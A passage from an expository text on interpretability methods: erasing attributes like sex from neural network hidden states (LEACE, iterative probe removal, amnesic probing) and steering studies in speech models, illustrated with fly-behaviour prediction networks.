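1. Fit a linear probe for the attribute and rescale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state: h′ = h − (w·h)w.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe does no better than chance.

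In the two-unit example, this procedure erases the fly's speed, which it should keep, along with its sex. The first probe reads h₁ − h₂, and removing that direction leaves both units equal to v + s/2. Sex is still there, half as strong and mixed with speed. The second round therefore removes the sum of the two units, which leaves both at zero.

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this damage. It first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the directions related to the attribute, then undoes the rescaling. For two classes, with h measured from the overall average, the result is

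h′ = h − Δμ · (w·h) / (w·Δμ)

Here w is a reading direction, found by the same kind of adjustment for variation as Sadeghi and Becker's w_λ. LEACE measures the attribute along w and subtracts it along a different direction. In the example, it measures s from h₁ − h₂ and subtracts it from h₁ only, so both units end up equal to v, which removes sex and leaves speed intact.

After LEACE, the average hidden state is the same for both sexes, and no linear probe can predict sex with lower log loss than a constant guess on the data used to fit the erasure. Information about sex can still survive in nonlinear form, for example in a pair of units whose signs match for males and differ for females, and a later layer could use it.

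The guarantee also weakens on new data. Naowarat and colleagues used separate sets of examples to find the directions, train the probe and test it. In HuBERT, a speech model trained without transcripts, they calculated the erasure from 40 speakers and applied it to 40 others, who remained partly identifiable. Using 1,172 speakers helped only a little when the method could remove just 40 dimensions. Removing hundreds of dimensions erased more of the speakers' identity, but these dimensions increasingly contained information about phones (speech sounds) as well. Erasing identity from any voice therefore seems to require data from many speakers and the removal of many directions.

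Sex is not always confined to one direction, even though it has only two classes. Naowarat and colleagues looked for a gender direction in BERT's representations of short biographies, once with the weights of an ordinary classifier and once with LEACE. Either direction alone was enough to identify gender about as well as the full representation. But after they removed the classifier's direction, they could still recover a good deal of gender information from the rest with a new probe.

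### Measuring the effect on prediction

To test whether a fly network uses sex, a researcher would erase sex from its hidden state, let it go on predicting, and calculate

increase = loss with erasure − loss without

Elazar and colleagues named this approach amnesic probing in 2021. In a recurrent network, the erasure has to be repeated at every step, because each new movement gives the network more evidence about the fly. A control that removes the same number of random directions is also necessary, since any change to the hidden state may harm the predictions.

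The expected effect is tiny if the attribute helps prediction only a little. In the example of two types of fly that turn left with probability 0.6 or 0.5, knowing the type saves about 0.005 nats per step. The saving has a standard deviation of about 0.1 nats across steps, so the researcher would need about 1,600 steps for the average saving to be two standard errors above zero. That is less than a minute of video at 30 frames per second, but successive frames of a real fly are far from independent, so the researcher would need many more.

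Body size complicates the test again because LEACE removes every average difference between the sexes, including the difference in encoded length. A network that had to predict the next measurement of body length would do worse even if it encoded nothing about sex beyond length. One remedy is to report the loss separately for each feature and check whether it rises for turning or wing movement. Another is to restore the erased length information by adding each fly's average length to the network's input and retraining the output layer in both conditions.

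A rise in the loss shows only that something useful was removed. Swapping the attribute is more informative because the forecast should then change in a particular direction. If a researcher replaces the part of a female fly's hidden state that marks sex with the corresponding part from a male, the forecast should include more chasing and wing extension. None of the fly or rodent studies described so far did this to a recurrent network's hidden state. Eyjolfsdottir and Branson's simulations came closest, but in them a real fly's movements and body measurements set the state.

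### Sex in speech recognisers

A change to a speech model can look complete when measured with a probe, yet have almost no effect on the output. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three models that transcribe English. Two of them, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, first learned from untranscribed speech. Linear probes identified the speaker's sex with a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.94 at the best layer.

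The models made more errors for some groups than for others, so the researchers tried moving the hidden states of the worse-served group towards those of the better-served one. They added a fixed vector at one layer, at every moment of the recording. In wav2vec 2.0, they steered 779 recordings of men towards "female". A probe at the next layer classified 8.09 per cent of them as female before the change and 99.87 per cent after it. The word error rate went from 36.76 to 36.88 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from none.

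Later layers undid the shift. At the last layer, the probe classified 41 per cent of the steered recordings as female, compared with 40 per cent of the unsteered ones. In the third model, Whisper, a similar shift lasted to the end of the part that processes sound, and the error rate fell by 0.24 percentage points. Across 22 selected settings for sex, age and accent, no group's error rate fell by as much as 0.7 points.

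This result is clearly disappointing for fairness, but it is weaker evidence about whether the models use sex. A model that used the speaker's sex to interpret vowels should make more errors, not fewer, when made to treat a man as a woman. A sharper test would check whether particular vowels change in the way that a higher or lower voice would predict. The researchers also picked these settings after trying many others, and they list the controls still to be run: random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels, vectors in the opposite direction, and vectors between two halves of the same group.

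### When nothing changes, and when too much does

If removing a unit or direction has no effect, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Suppose two units are both +1 for males and −1 for females, and the network acts on the sign of their sum. Setting either unit to zero leaves the sign unchanged, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would abolish the network's response to sex. The sentiment unit and gender in BERT both show this kind of redundancy. Removing the sentiment unit barely affected a classifier, and gender remained readable in BERT after the removal of a direction that was sufficient to read it. A recurrent network can also rebuild what it lost from the next few movements, much as the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 reversed the shift. A null result is therefore convincing only if a newly trained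 probe cannot find the attribute at any later layer or step.

Positive results have the opposite weakness. Training shapes how a network responds to the hidden states that real sequences produce, but its response to other states is largely accidental. If males and females differ by one standard deviation along some direction, adding a vector eight standard deviations long creates a state that no fly has produced. The predicted movements may then change a lot for reasons unrelated to sex. Even the sentiment experiment carries some of this risk, because Radford and colleagues held the unit at an extreme throughout, while in real reviews it rises and falls.

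Researchers can reduce the risk by taking the new value from a real animal of the other sex that is moving in a similar way, instead of choosing an arbitrary strength. They can check that the altered states lie within the normal range and that predictions that should not depend on sex stay the same. The effect should also grow smoothly with the size of the change and reverse when the vector is reversed. Researchers can add random vectors of the same length to measure how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause.
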